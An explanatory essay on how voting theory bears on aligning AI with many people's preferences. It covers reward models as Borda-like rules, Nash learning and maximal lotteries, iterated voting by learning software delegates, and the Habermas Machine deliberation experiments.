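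Brandl and Brandt therefore also drop the requirement that the group's preferences form a ranking in their 2017 paper. Without lotteries, relaxing this requirement tends to lead to oligarchies, but with them, the group can still choose when its preferences are cyclic. The delegates as a group still prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, but there is a lottery over the three that no other lottery beats. Once the ranking requirement is dropped, only one rule that treats all voters alike satisfies Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions. It compares lotteries by their expected majority margins, and the maximal lotteries are the best ones under this rule.

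The fourth budget proposal, d, illustrates independence. It loses to a and c by 90 to 10 but beats b by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery gives d no chance of winning, and a, b and c have the same chances whether or not d is on the list.

The result also requires people to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome when both are drawn. A delegate who ranks a over b over c must then be indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c, even if the delegate likes b almost as much as a and considers c a disaster. This escape from Arrow's theorem therefore cannot take the strength of preferences into account.

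### One score for many people

Without relabelling, if the urn holds equal numbers of balls for every option, the options win rounds in proportion to their Borda scores, so a Condorcet winner may win barely more often than its rivals. The usual way of training language models on human preferences has a similar problem.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, to everybody's choices at once. The standard version assumes that the probability of someone preferring response x to response y depends only on the difference between their scores:

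P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point difference gives 73%. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

No set of scores can represent a cycle, because a would need a higher score than b, b a higher score than c, and c a higher score than a. For Condorcet's profile, the best fit gives all three the same score, so the reward model predicts even odds in every comparison, although two-thirds of the people prefer the same option in each one.

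Scores can go wrong without a cycle, too. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, cite a proof by Anand Siththaranjan and two co-authors that this kind of training in effect applies the Borda count. They illustrate the consequences with five people's favourite colours:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
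| 2 | red | green | blue |
| 3 | blue | red | green |

If everyone compares every pair of colours, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green on the list, blue would win by three comparisons to two. This scoring fails Arrow's independence condition in the same way as the Borda count does in ordinary elections.

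Training a language model on people's comparisons turns their preferences into a probability distribution over responses, so the training method is a voting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and ten co-authors argue that developers should draw on voting theory when people's feedback conflicts. Standard reward models treat such conflict as noise around a single shared opinion. Voting theorists have studied for decades how different rules handle real disagreement, and developers can use their results to choose a rule with the properties they want.

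### A game between policies

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback as an alternative to reward scores. It uses the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, and these probabilities can form a cycle.

Training then becomes a game between two policies. A policy is a language model treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person would prefer its response. In practice, the model usually plays against itself. Over many rounds, training raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the model's other responses. The goal is an equilibrium policy, against which no rival can win more than half of the comparisons.

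Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery over responses, provided that an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each side. Under that condition, a response's win rate against another is 50% plus half its majority margin, so a policy that does as well as possible in one game also does as well as possible in the other. Among the budget delegates, for example, a's margin over b is 40%, so its win rate is 70%.

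Training data normally record only which response people chose, not whether they were indifferent. The result still holds if indifferent people choose at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend showing the two responses in random order, because people may favour whichever comes first.

To test the theory, the researchers trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. For each experiment, they drew 2,048 comparisons from simulated people with fixed rankings. One copy learned from a reward model and another through self-play.

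| Simulated preferences | Answer after training on scores | Answer after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five people above | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Condorcet's cycle | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

Green got the highest score in the last experiment only by chance. All three colours should have scored the same, but training always introduces small random differences, and the model learned to favour the colour that happened to score highest. Developers can reduce this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which makes the result a compromise between that behaviour and what people prefer.

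The experiments show that self-play can find the right lottery when there are three one-word answers. Most prompts have far more possible responses, and people will never compare most of them, so training must rely on estimated preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that the best response may also depend on context, since a joke may suit a comedy show but not an office.

The later rounds involve only the policies. In these experiments, people's comparisons were fixed before training began, so the model couldn't respond to changes in their views. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest the urn as a starting point for a version that keeps learning.

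### A separate urn for each kind of user

Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, adapts the urn for recommender systems and language models. A neural network takes a description of a user, which might include past behaviour or demographic data, and estimates how many balls each option should have in an urn for users of that kind. Training repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a user at random and draws two options from the network's urn for that user.
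2. The user chooses between them.
3. The system adjusts the network so that its output moves towards an urn with one more ball for the winner and one fewer for the loser.
4. Occasionally, the system also replaces a ball with one for a random option.

Popular options come up more often, so the system concentrates its questions on the comparisons that matter most. When users' preferences form a cycle, the network's output can keep oscillating, as the mixture in an urn can. Heymann therefore trains a second network on the outputs from the whole run to average out the oscillations.

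Heymann tested the method on artificial data. Users and options were points on a plane, and users preferred whichever option was closer to them. The network received only the grid square that each user was in. In five reported comparisons, the trained system won half the time against maximal lotteries calculated separately for each square, which is the most that any system can win against a maximal lottery. Against Borda winners it won between 62% and 78% of the time. Heymann describes these experiments as preliminary and leaves a test at realistic scale to future work.

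People whom the system describes differently can thus get different answers, and only users with the same description have to share a lottery. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, goes further and learns a compact reward model for each person. These models serve as a jury, so developers can update a system as people's values change without repeating the costly original training.

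### Narrow majorities and strong preferences

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, a maximal lottery chooses the first response every time, so repeating the vote does not help the minority. In the series of ten decisions with a bloc of 60 against a bloc of 40, the majority's choice is always the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery would give the majority all ten decisions. A random ballot would give the minority four on average.

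Majority margins also count a mild preference as much as a passionate one. In the colour example that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use against reward scores, training on scores favours red over the majority's choice, blue, but red is arguably the better compromise. Nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. If a first choice is worth two points to each person, a second choice one and a third choice nothing, red gives the group seven points and blue six. However, each comparison records only which response a person preferred, so neither method measures how strongly the two people dislike blue.

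One response to disagreement is to leave it unresolved. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi et al., 2025) ranks two items only if a large enough share of people agree on their order. This protects minorities from being outvoted on contested questions, but a language model still has to give some answer to those questions.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, suggest having the model give several answers and letting each user pick the one they like best. They point out that models from Nash learning are poorly suited to this. If a narrow majority prefers one response, the equilibrium policy gives only that response, so asking for ten answers produces the same answer ten times.

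They solve this by adding players to the game, using k + 1 players to train a model that will offer k responses. Each player submits one response and wins if a randomly chosen user strictly prefers it to all the others. A response that everybody else is already giving can't win, so the players have a reason to serve users whom the others neglect.

Suppose 80% of users prefer response x, 20% prefer y, and the model will offer two responses, so the game has three players. In the equilibrium where they all use the same policy, each gives x with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3. A player who gives x wins only if both others give y and the user prefers x, with probability 1/9 × 80%, or about 8.9%. A player who gives y wins with the same probability, 4/9 × 20%, so nobody gains by changing their policy.

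| | Nash learning, two responses | Three-player game, two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a user in the majority sees x | 100% | 89% |
| Chance that a user in the minority sees y | 0% | 56% |

Cai and Zheng prove that k responses from such an equilibrium policy will match or beat any single rival response for at least k/(k + 1) of users on average. That is 67% for two responses and 90% for nine. If k + 1 responses all come from the same policy, at most one can be a user's strict favourite, so each has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of winning. In equilibrium, no rival policy can do better than that against k responses from the equilibrium policy. No other method can guarantee more in general, because if k + 1 responses are each the favourite of an equal share of users, a model that offers k of them will lose to the remaining one for 1/(k + 1) of users.

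The equilibrium may be hard to find. Self-play reliably reaches it in the two-player game, but has no general guarantee of doing so with three or more players. Cai and Zheng do prove that if standard gradient updates settle on a policy, that policy is an equilibrium. The method also depends on users being able to choose different outcomes. A chatbot can offer each person a choice of answers, but the 100 delegates all have to accept a single budget.

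## Software voters that learn over repeated elections

Nash learning trains a single model on everybody's comparisons. Another possibility is to give each person a software voter of their own, and let these voters repeat an election until one option keeps winning. A proposal from 2020, called iterated voting games, recommends this for AI systems that have to act for many people at once. It has four steps:

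1. The system learns what each person wants from two sources: what they do and what they approve of.
2. It builds an AI delegate for each person, which is a software agent that votes on that person's behalf.
3. The delegates vote repeatedly and adjust their ballots after seeing the results.
4. The voting ends when there is an unambiguous winner.

### Letting delegates vote strategically

The first step separates people's preferences from their biases by comparing what they do with what they approve of. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because many combinations of preferences and biases can lead to the same actions. But people often approve of things they don't do. Someone may spend their whole salary every month and still approve of a plan that automatically saves a tenth of it. The proposal's author argues that preferences stay the same whether a person is acting or approving, so a difference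 between the two points to a bias, which in this case might be impatience.

The difference doesn't show which source is biased, since the person may approve of saving only because it sounds responsible. The author accepts that people would still have to label some examples of bias for the system. The method also works only if people's biases change more between acting and approving than their preferences do.

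Most research on teaching human values to AI concerns one person's preferences and leaves combining those of many people for later. The author thinks this is a mistake, because even a system that runs a hospital has to weigh many people's wishes. An earlier project on kidney exchanges asked people to compare patients in pairs, then fitted a score to each type of patient with the same formula that standard reward models use. The author doubts that such a simple method could handle more complicated preferences, and notes that one-shot votes are subject to the impossibility theorems. The proposal therefore lets delegates vote strategically and relies on their changes of ballot to lead the group to a stable result.

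The author calls the ideal version of this result a "coherent extrapolated framework", a name adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The author concedes that the framework might not give Yudkowsky's answer, because it fixes in advance how to combine preferences, with everybody counting equally. The author also concedes that all the other problems of learning one person's preferences remain, and leaves to experiments the question of which voting rules suit learning delegates.

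Gibbard's theorem still applies to this scheme, because the delegates do the job of the clerk who votes on everybody's behalf. If there are three or more possible outcomes, no dictator, and the delegates don't use chance, somebody can sometimes gain by misleading their own delegate.

### A referendum that everybody loses

The proposal cites as evidence a study in which simple learning agents voted repeatedly and reached sensible results. The study appears to be Liekah's 2019 thesis, *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, which tests the three learning rules the proposal names. Its agents vote in referendums with several yes-or-no questions, where a majority decides each question separately.

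Liekah illustrates the difficulty with three voters and three questions. The table shows the points each voter gives to every possible result, with each result written as the list of questions that pass.

| Points | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
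| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 0 | All | All | All |

If everyone votes for their favourite result, all three questions pass, each by two votes to one. This is every voter's worst result. Passing only questions 1 and 3 would give the voters 6, 7 and 5 points, an average of 6.

Every voter wants each question to pass unless the other two do, but they can't express this in three separate yes-or-no votes. Researchers call this the separability problem. There is also no Condorcet winner, because the three results in which exactly two questions pass form a Condorcet cycle.

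Repeating the vote can help. If voter 1 stops supporting question 2, only questions 1 and 3 pass, and no voter can then get a better result by changing their own vote alone. But the equilibrium depends on who moves first. If voter 2 moves first, their best response is to drop question 1, so questions 2 and 3 pass. If voter 3 moves first, questions 1 and 2 pass. The first to move always gets 6 points, while one of the others gets 7 and the other 5.

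If all three voters make their best responses at the same time, the result is much worse:

| Round | Voter 1 supports | Voter 2 supports | Voter 3 supports | Questions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 3 | All | All | All | All |

In the second round, each voter drops one question, expecting the others to keep their votes the same, so every question fails. In the third round, each voter adds the two questions on which their vote would be decisive. This returns the group to its worst result, and this time the vote is unanimous, so no single voter can change it.

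In the same referendum, a voter could gain by misleading their delegate. If delegates move one at a time, starting with voter 1's, questions 1 and 3 pass, which is voter 3's third choice. Now suppose voter 3's delegate has wrongly learned that voter 3's first choice is for only question 2 to pass, and that their second is for questions 1 and 2 to pass. Questions 1 and 2 then pass in the first count, and no delegate can improve on this result, so voter 3 gets their true second choice.

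### Repeating referendums in simulations and in the laboratory

In *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*, Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014) proposed letting voters revise their ballots after each count. They tested this in computer simulations of elections with two and three questions, using preferences that lead to bad results in a single vote. Repeating the vote significantly improved average welfare.

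In *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, Grandi, Lang and colleagues tried the method with people. Groups of three, five or seven chose a row and a column of a small payoff table by majority vote. Participants didn't know each other's payoffs, but they saw the counts after each round and could all revise their votes at once. Voting stopped when the same result came up three times in a row, or after 12 rounds.

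Here are the payoffs from one of the elections, which had seven voters:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 to 3, each | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Voters 4 to 6, each | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 0 | 23 | 22 | 9 |

If voters 1 to 3 don't know how the others will vote, they have good reason to choose the bottom row, where they get 4 or 1 instead of 0 or 3. Voters 4 to 6 have the same reason to choose the right-hand column. Voter 7 wants both, so the bottom right can win with four votes for its row and four for its column. It can win even though six of the seven voters prefer either the top right or the bottom left to it.

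*Can AI and Democracy Be Reconciled?* (Grandi, 2024) reports on five repeated elections with 147 participants in all. Average welfare rose significantly in four of them and stayed the same in the fifth. Four of the five elections had a Condorcet winner. Between the first and last rounds, its success rate rose from 35% to 49% in one election, stayed at 24% in another, and fell in the other two, from 52% to 29% and from 29% to 18%.

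The fall from 52% to 29% occurred in the election shown above, where the Condorcet winner is the top right. Welfare could still rise because the bottom left is almost as good in total, so groups that moved there from the bottom right gained a lot. Grandi and colleagues conclude that repetition helped people avoid bad results more than it helped them find the best one.

Participants were far from perfect strategists. They changed their ballot 46% of the time when doing so could have improved the result, and 35% of the time when they weren't decisive and hadn't got their favourite result. The researchers also chose preferences that were likely to cause problems in a single vote, which left plenty of room for repetition to help. In a similar experiment with ordinary plurality elections, Meir and two co-authors found no significant gain in welfare.

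### When voting on several questions settles down

Plurality voting on a single issue converges if voters start with honest ballots and make best responses one at a time. In *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*, Kavner, Meir and colleagues (2023) show that convergence is not guaranteed with even two yes-or-no questions, using an example in which three voters start with honest ballots and change their vote on one question at a time.

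| Change of ballot | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no | No, no |
| Voter 1 changes question 1 | Yes, yes | No, no | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| Voter 2 changes question 2 | Yes, yes | No, yes | Yes, no | Yes, yes |
| Voter 1 changes question 1 back | No, yes | No, yes | Yes, no | No, yes |

Voter 2 then changes question 2 back, and the cycle starts again. Voter 1 wants question 1 to pass only if question 2 fails, so each change by voter 2 gives voter 1 a reason to reverse its own last change. Only one voter has a reason to change at each step, so having the voters move in a different order can't break the cycle.

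Kavner and colleagues prove that either of two conditions rules out such cycles when all questions are yes-or-no:

- All voters can take the questions in one shared order, so that their opinion on each question depends only on the results of earlier ones. For example, wedding guests' choice of wine may depend on the main course, as long as nobody's choice of main course depends on the wine.
- Voters are uncertain about the counts, but know more about the question they are currently reconsidering than about the others.

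The voters in the three-question referendum don't meet the first condition, because their opinion on each question depends on the other two. Neither condition is enough if a question has more than two possible answers.

In simulations with 7 to 19 voters, cycles were common when voters knew the exact counts. When they were even slightly uncertain about the counts, only five of the sampled electorates cycled. Uncertain voters change their ballots less often because they can't be sure a change will help. Repeated voting improved average welfare, but by less as uncertainty grew.

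### Learning from the last winner

The voters in these models know the count, exactly or roughly, and work out a best response. The simulated voters in *Learning agents for iterative voting* (Airiau, Grandi and Perotto, 2017) learn only who won each plurality election, and receive a reward that depends on how much they like the winner.

The agents use reinforcement learning: they try different actions and come to favour those that have brought the highest rewards. Each agent is like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, where each machine is a candidate it could vote for. The payouts also change as the other agents learn.

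Grandi (2022) reports in *Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making* that nine agents voting on seven candidates elected the Condorcet winner about 85% of the time after some 300 elections. This was a higher rate than repeated best responses and many standard one-shot rules achieved. After only 50 to 100 elections, the agents found the Condorcet winner about as often as the Borda count did.

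Most groups of people couldn't realistically vote 300 times on one decision, but software can do it in very little time, which is a practical argument for software delegates. However, the 85% is an average over 7,331 simulated electorates that all had a Condorcet winner, so it doesn't show how the agents behave in a majority cycle. Grandi counts this study as initial work towards a further step, testing repeated voting among artificial agents that act as proxies for people.

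### Two ways to explore and two ways to keep score

Liekah applied the same approach to referendums. With three questions, an agent has eight possible ballots, and with six questions it has 64. Each agent keeps an estimate of how much reward each ballot brings. Since a purely greedy agent always casts the ballot with the highest estimate, it may never discover a better one. Liekah therefore compared two rules that make agents explore:

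- An ε-greedy agent casts a random ballot 10% of the time and otherwise the one with the highest estimate.
- An agent that uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each ballot's estimate and picks the highest total. The bonus is √(ln t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N is how often the agent has cast that ballot, so neglected ballots get a larger bonus.

Liekah also compared two reward scales. With three questions, the linear scale gives an agent 7 for its favourite result, 6 for its second choice and so on down to 0. The exponential scale gives 1/2 for the favourite, 1/4 for the second choice, 1/8 for the third and so on. Each setting ran for 2,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 500 simulated referendums.

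| Questions | Agents | Linear rewards | Exponential rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | UCB learns faster and reaches better results | ε-greedy does well quickly, UCB slowly |
| 3 | 15 | Slower improvement, with UCB ahead | No significant improvement for ε-greedy, and slow improvement for UCB |
| 4 | 3 | UCB soon settles on a good result | ε-greedy does well quickly, UCB takes far longer |
| 4 | 5 | ε-greedy ends slightly ahead | ε-greedy does well quickly, UCB improves slowly |
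| 4 | 15 | Both improve | No important improvement |
| 6 | 3 | ε-greedy improves a lot | No worthwhile improvement |

With six questions and 15 agents, ε-greedy agents on the linear scale also improved steadily. Purely greedy agents, which Liekah tested with four questions, got stuck on mediocre results. Agents can get stuck in the three-question referendum too. Once everybody votes yes to everything, no agent can discover a better result unless another one also experiments.

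The formula for the bonus helps explain why UCB does badly on the exponential scale. If an agent has tried each of the 64 ballots about 31 times by round 2,000, the bonus is still about 0.49, while even the agent's favourite result gives a reward of only 0.5. The bonus is large enough to hide most differences between good and bad ballots, so the agent keeps trying nearly all of them. On the linear scale, the same bonus equals about half a place in the agent's ranking.

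Both scales describe the same ranking of results, so a person's ranking gives no reason to choose one over the other. But the choice can determine whether the group escapes a bad result. If delegates used different scales, some people might also get better service than others for reasons unrelated to what they want.

Learning is harder in large groups because an agent's ballot affects its reward less often. If everybody votes at random, an agent casts the deciding vote on a given question 50% of the time in a group of three, 21% in a group of 15, and about 2.5% in a group of 1,001. The other agents' experiments also add noise. With 15 ε-greedy agents, at least one casts a random ballot in 79% of rounds.

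Liekah expected average scores to rise and stabilise, and in many settings they did, but no theorem guarantees this. A single agent with enough trials can learn the best action in a fixed environment, but here each agent's environment includes other agents that are still learning. Agents that always explore 10% of the time never settle completely, so it may be unclear when to end an election among them. Phasing out the exploration would let the voting settle, though possibly on a bad result.

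### More voters and more realistic elections

*Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) simulated far larger electorates, based on real elections in which residents of Aarau in Switzerland and Toulouse in France chose local projects for public funding. In Aarau, each of the 1,703 voters could divide ten tokens among 33 projects in almost 1.5 billion ways. Each simulated voter had its own neural network, which chose a project for each token separately and so had to estimate only 330 values.

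The trained agents appeared to do much better than the real voters. When the Method of Equal Shares picked the winners in Aarau, the average real voter had voted for 16.9% of the winning projects, compared with 31.1% for the average agent. Satisfaction was also more equal among the agents. They did this mainly by voting for cheaper projects, since the budget could cover more of them.

However, much of this success comes from how the simulation defines rewards and satisfaction. An agent earns a reward when a project wins only if it gave that project tokens and shares some of the project's aims. It can therefore raise its reward without changing the outcome, by moving tokens to an acceptable project that was going to win anyway. Similarly, the satisfaction measure compares the winners with the ballot the agent finally cast, not with what the agent would have liked best. This design makes learning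 easier in a large electorate, where a single ballot rarely decides anything, but it isn't what a person would want from a delegate. In Toulouse, the part of the budget that went to each voter's chosen projects fell from €667 to €502 under Equal Shares.

Learning agents can also reach a stable result that is worse than necessary. Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026), in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, trained up to 40 agents to elect committees from up to 20 candidates. Each election had a single round of voting, but the agents trained on many elections. When they knew everybody's preferences, they learned to misreport their own whenever doing so benefited them, often by withholding approval from their favourite candidate.

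When the agents knew only their own preferences, they settled on approving a few top choices. No agent could gain much by changing its strategy alone, and every elected committee met the standard tests of proportional representation, including extended justified representation (EJR). But the agents often approved too few candidates for the good of the group. Requiring each agent to approve a number of candidates equal to at least 40% of the seats (four for a committee of ten) raised total welfare in about half of the 576 settings tested and lowered it in 3%. A designer of software delegates may therefore have to restrict how they vote, even if they reliably reach an equilibrium.

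### Errors that more rounds cannot correct

In most of these simulations, the researchers gave each agent a complete set of preferences. The proposal's delegates would first have to learn theirs from a person's actions and approvals, and their mistakes would carry over into every vote. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer option A to option B, and the system wrongly concludes that six of the 55 prefer B. The delegates would then choose B by 51 to 49, and repeating the vote wouldn't help, because none of them has information that would correct the error.

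Random errors partly cancel out in a large group, but the method for telling preferences from biases could easily produce errors that lean one way, which do not cancel out. If the system treated every gap between what people do and what they approve of as impatience, for example, all the delegates might vote for more saving than their owners want.

Adams and colleagues came closest to using real people's preferences, but they had to guess them from one ballot per person. They made what they call "a crude assumption", that voters cared about every aim of every project they had supported. Someone who voted for a park because it was nearby would therefore count as an environmentalist. They also warn that predicting votes from past behaviour leaves people little room to change. They therefore use the simulation to look for general lessons, such as the advantage of cheaper projects, and not to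 tell individual voters how to vote.

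## The Habermas Machine: statements revised after criticism

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine predicts how people would vote, as a system of software delegates does, but it uses the predictions only to choose between drafts of a statement. The people themselves then rank and criticise the chosen drafts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their summary held that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

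The options here are paragraphs of text, and none of them exists until the participants have written down what they think.

### From opinions to a group statement

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never talk to each other. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words.
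2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 statements that might express the group's view.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements, and a real election picks the winner.
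6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The machine produces revised statements in the same way, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rank these too.
8. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The smaller model is a reward model trained with the same formula as chatbot reward models, but it also takes the participant's own opinion as input, so one draft can get five different scores for five people. The scores are used only to rank the drafts for each person, so disagreement remains when the election starts.

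A 2022 predecessor added up the predicted levels of agreement instead. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to be wary of this. Adding up the levels assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, which Arrow also doubted, and it may reward people who exaggerate.

The machine can propose compromises that no participant has raised. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session about compulsory voting in which the winning statement suggested that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion. None of the participants had mentioned this idea.

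### Choosing a draft by the Schulze method

All the elections, simulated and real, use the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that compares options by the strongest chains of majority victories between them. Suppose nine people rank three drafts:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Draft a beats b by seven to two, b beats c by six to three, and c beats a by five to four, so there is a majority cycle. The strength of a chain is the number of votes for the winning side in its narrowest victory. For every two drafts, the method compares the strongest chain in each direction:

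| Pair | Chain in favour of the first | Chain in favour of the second | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a beats b: 7 | b beats c, c beats a: 5 | a |
| a and c | a beats b, b beats c: 6 | c beats a: 5 | a |
| b and c | b beats c: 6 | c beats a, a beats b: 5 | b |

Draft a is ahead of both others and wins, although five of the nine people prefer c to it. That majority is the narrowest of the three, and the method in effect discards it. A Condorcet winner always wins, because no chain of victories leads to it from any other option.

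According to the explainer, the researchers chose the Schulze method partly because it is independent of clones, which matters because a language model may write nearly the same statement twice. Suppose it also writes a′, a near copy of a. Two of a's four supporters slightly prefer a′, and everybody else ranks it just below a. In a plurality vote, a and a′ would get two votes each and c would win with three, but a still wins under the Schulze method.

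The other reason was resistance to strategic voting, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem means the resistance can't be complete. If the two people who rank a last both moved c to the top of their ballots, c would beat both rivals and win, giving them their second choice. One of them acting alone could force a tie between a and c. The method also violates Arrow's independence condition. If the machine had not written b, c would have beaten a by five to four.

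### Machine and human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 439 participants formed 75 groups, each with a randomly chosen member as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay for writing statements that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statements to the mediators' 56% of the time.

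The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more when the researchers adjusted for length. A separate set of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The machine's win over amateur mediators was modest. The experiment also did not test revision, because neither the machine nor the human mediator received critiques.

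The researchers also tested versions of the machine without some of its components. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. Much of the benefit therefore comes from predicting people's rankings and counting them, and less from training the first model to write better drafts. This was true on average, but not every time. In the session on compulsory voting, which compared several versions, the full machine wrote the winning initial statement, but a version without the simulated election wrote the winning revised statement.

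Predicting rankings well took special training. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024, did better than chance but worse than the small reward model.

### What the second round changes

Critiques made participants like the statements more. In the three main sets of groups, the 1,692 participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put more work into the revised statement. To check this, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some generated with the critiques and some without. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements generated with the critiques.

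The revisions also gave more weight to the minority. The researchers used software to turn each text into 768 numbers representing its meaning, then measured where each opinion and statement fell on a line between "no" and "yes". On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision then meets some of the objections.

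The measure is rough, because an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed with the proposal.

Participants' opinions also changed, but the researchers can't separate the effect of the critiques from that of the first statements, because they asked for people's positions only before the first question and after the last one. They measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Average agreement rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first of the three main sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

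Reading other people's views alone did not have this effect. In a control experiment, 372 people in 75 groups rated each other's opinions without seeing group statements, and agreement stayed the same. The experiment also left out the critiques, so it shows the value of mediation as a whole rather than of the second round.

Opinions also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, even though those rounds had no critiques. This suggests that a good statement, whether written by a person or the machine, may be enough to change minds without a second round.

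Participants' reports suggest that the statements changed more than the participants' views did. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought.

Although the revised statements gave extra weight to the minority, the majority side gained members more often. It grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority side grew in only 20–26%. So someone in the minority might see their objection in the final statement and still end up with fewer people on their side.

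### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from an online recruitment site. To test the machine on a more representative group, the researchers recruited 200 people with the help of the Sortition Foundation, which helps run citizens' assemblies. The group matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Unlike participants in a Deliberative Poll, they heard no experts and had no briefing phase.

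Agreement within groups rose as before. On five of the nine questions, there was also some evidence that opinion across the whole assembly had shifted:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
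| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and weaker for the rest. Views on Brexit did not change. On asylum, the shift turned a minority into a narrow majority, so a vote held afterwards could have had a different result.

A political slant in the language model might have pushed people in these directions, so the researchers checked whether groups moved more towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. The estimated effect was positive but too small to distinguish from chance.

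### When the list of options isn't fixed

Arrow's theorem takes the list of options as given, and a better list can remove the problem. Suppose the critiques in the nine-person example lead the machine to write a fourth draft, d, and all nine people rank it second. Draft d beats a by five to four, b by seven to two and c by six to three. It is a Condorcet winner, although nobody has changed how they rank the other three drafts.

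A new draft can also make things worse. If statements behave like the policies in McKelvey's theorem, the machine could keep writing drafts that a majority prefers to the last winner, and the result would depend on when it stopped. The experiments stopped after one revision. The machine also has some of an agenda setter's power, because people can vote only for the drafts it shows them.

The list of options is fixed again if it includes every text the machine could write. The whole procedure, including the opinions and critiques, is then a game form. The language model draws its drafts partly at random, so the relevant limit is Gibbard's 1977 theorem on schemes that involve chance. Participants have more ways to manipulate this procedure than an ordinary vote, since what they write affects both the drafts and the machine's prediction of their rankings. Rankings limit what people gain by exaggerating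 when the votes are counted, but not while the model is drafting. Someone who mildly opposes compulsory voting could write a furious opinion to pull all 16 drafts toward their side.

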